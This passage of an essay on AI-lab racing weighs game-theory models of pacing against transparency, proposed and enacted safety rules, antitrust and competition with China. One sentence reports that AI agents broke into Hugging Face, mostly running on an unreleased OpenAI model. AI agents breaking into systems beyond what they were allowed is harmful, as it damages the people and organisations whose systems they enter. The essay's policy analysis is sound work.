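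With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about 0.09 periods. At a hazard of 0.9, the lag can be up to 0.61 periods, and at 1 or above it can be any length. But whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also a possible outcome, even at a high hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing a lab's internal progress. That works only if rivals learn what the evaluators found. When a lab redacts most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, rivals have to rely on the evaluators' conclusions.

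Transparency can make a race more dangerous in the Armstrong model, but the teams in that model cannot respond to a rival's move. Labs that release several AI models a year can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result applies better to them.

They assume that hidden models are harmless until deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If hidden models can cause a disaster before deployment, racing in secret is less attractive to the firm doing it and more dangerous for everyone else.

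### How much faster three labs race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much outcomes might differ between labs racing and labs following a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses 5% of its chips for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. The first lab to reach that final level is the most likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

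When the labs race, each puts half its chips into capability research, and they get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximises their joint payoff stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. The rule allows only 0.06% of chips for capability research, which nearly halts that research at first. The labs still reach the end of the period because their stock of chips doubles every six months and ends up almost 3,000 times as large.

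The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs, including the 50% research share, so these figures are not forecasts.

In the model, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25 percentage points coming from getting the money earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Because of the hazard externality, the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so it keeps speeding up until a month saved adds 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the cumulative hazard. Under the common rule, the labs stop when a month saved adds 0.25%.

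| | Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Each lab counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed improves the odds of winning** | Stops at 8.3% a month; 75% risk | Stops at 2.75% a month; 33% risk |
| **Speed doesn't affect who wins** | Stops at 0.75% a month; 12% risk | Stops at 0.25% a month; 6% risk |

The contest between labs and the hazard externality multiply each other, so the share of risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is 65%. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

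The case against the contest follows partly from the method's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs would choose a 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces it. This is a serious limit because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months.

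If one careful lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% by itself, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large drop, but it is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, and the careful lab has to nearly stop competing to get it. Even a common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months lowers the risk further, to 47%.

Requiring more safety work has a similar limit if the labs remain free to race. When all three have to spend 25% of their chips on safety, they raise capability research to 75% by taking chips from their customers, and the risk falls only to 54%. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the labs would respond by speeding up, leaving the risk at 66%.

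Gan concludes that audits alone would not slow the race. That result is almost inevitable in this model because each lab picks one research share for the whole period and can't react to anything an audit reveals. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, so the same audit could help them pace each other if the rival saw its results. Together, the two papers suggest that audits will have little effect on the pace of development unless labs can see and respond to each other's results.

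Gan also finds that open publication would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

### Which proposals make speed less rewarding

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder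 of Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for ways to slow down in future, not for anyone to slow down now. The letter doesn't change the reward for speed or how risk is reported. It may have changed what the labs believe about each other, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, but signing didn't require the companies to give anything up.

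The government had already delayed some models. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those orders reduced the reward for finishing a model early, but they restricted only access to finished models, so the labs could still train new ones.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, each company is to have four layers of control: internal safety controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026) reports in *White House says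 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The accord doesn't limit speed and affects only how companies report risk. Even its effect on reporting is limited, because companies don't have to publish the audits. A board may learn from an audit that its own lab is careless, but rivals won't find out when a lab is being careful.

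State laws mostly concern reporting too. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At its autumn revenue rate, Anthropic would take in that amount in less than seven minutes. The law also penalises a company for breaking its own published protocol, which gives a promise to halt some legal force but also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for protocols and incident reports.

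The main sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois don't think such laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they say coordinated pacing is probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe. They ask the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

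The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. Signing is voluntary and each company sets its own limits, but the AI Act behind the code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $81 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of the computing that Anthropic's six-week delay could have wasted. A fine that large could change when a company decides to launch a model. The code still doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop models whose risks the lab considers acceptable.

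Amodei's November proposal for American legislation is the only one of these plans that would limit speed directly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
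3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A new model with much greater capabilities would have to wait before it could help improve future models.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first and third principles improve reporting. The second makes cutting corners less rewarding, because a lab gains little from rushing out a model that the government then blocks. But a lab would still gain from being first with a model that passes. Only the fourth and fifth principles directly limit speed.

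Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

A waiting period slows every lab equally, so a lab that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning, as Gan notes of common rules in general. The lab could, for example, let a new model rewrite its training code and describe the work as testing. The fourth and fifth principles therefore depend on the evaluators in the third.

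In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Liability makes a lab count more of the danger it creates. In Gan's table, making each lab count all the danger to the industry cuts the risk from 75% to 33%, which is better than the common rule with a 12-month limit. Courts could not achieve this for the worst disasters, because a company that no longer exists can't pay damages, but liability should work better for accidents that the company survives.

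| Step | Is it binding? | Does it reduce the reward for speed? | What it adds to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | No | Nothing |
| White House Accord | No | No | Audits, which companies need not publish |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Hardly | Safety protocols and serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with the AI Act behind it | Somewhat, for models over a company's own risk limit | Risk reports to the EU's AI Office |
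| Amodei's principles 1 and 3 | Proposed as law | No | Risk assessments and independent checks |
| Amodei's principle 2 | Proposed as law | Yes, for models the government would block | Independent test results |
| Amodei's principles 4 and 5 | Proposed as law | Yes | Little |

The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now support safety legislation.

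### What competition law allows

American antitrust law is strictest about agreements between competitors on prices or output. If three labs agreed to postpone their next models, that could look like an agreement to limit output, and the pacing framework that state legislators want the labs to negotiate would carry the same risk. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

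Joint work on safety standards is easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that gives qualifying joint ventures and standards work a "rule of reason" review, in which the authorities weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the regular standards meetings planned under the White House Accord might raise antitrust concerns.

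The worry behind these rules is legitimate, because Gan's common rule is defined as the one that maximises the labs' joint payoff, and a cartel would choose the same rule. Customers would get more computing power from existing models but wait years longer for better ones. The model has no prices or consumer demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off, leaving aside the lower risk of catastrophe.

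A law that sets the pace for everyone avoids the antitrust problem, because the labs would not need an agreement. Labs could also slow down without a law or an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sets its speed by watching the other's, and American courts generally don't treat parallel behaviour as illegal without some kind of agreement. This is another reason to let labs see each other's progress. However, a chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if a rival does the same comes closer to proposing an agreement.

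### Capture, China and plans that may be too small

Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Race models give this objection some support. In Gan's model, labs race faster as their number rises from two to four, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make the race safer and also make the incumbents richer.

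The objection applies more to some proposals than to others. Mandatory testing by licensed assessors is easier for Anthropic to afford than for a start-up. A waiting period for models with much greater capabilities mostly restrains the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up, so an incumbent that only wanted protection would have little reason to request one. SB 53 avoids the problem by exempting smaller companies.

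China could also catch up while American labs slow down. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow Chinese developers. The measures Stanton quotes from him include strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If American labs are six to twelve months ahead, as Amodei believes, a waiting period that delays them by three and a half to five months would fit within that lead, though a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Gan's common rule takes 51 months longer than racing, so it would need China's participation or a way to hold China back for four years.

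Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project draw a similar conclusion. They support Amodei's first three principles and like the waiting period, but think the plan as a whole falls well short. In their view, getting the risk very low requires many years of slower progress, and the United States doesn't have that long a lead. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. They also prefer limiting the computing power labs can use for AI research to blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

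Gan's results aren't independent support for this view because they rely on the AI Futures Project's own scenario. The underlying disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and colleagues don't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. American law and a modest lead might buy enough time if Amodei is right, but no domestic rule can if Lifland and colleagues are right.

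An early pause is a gamble because the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would negotiate. Amodei still rejects one, but in his November essay he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Such a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.
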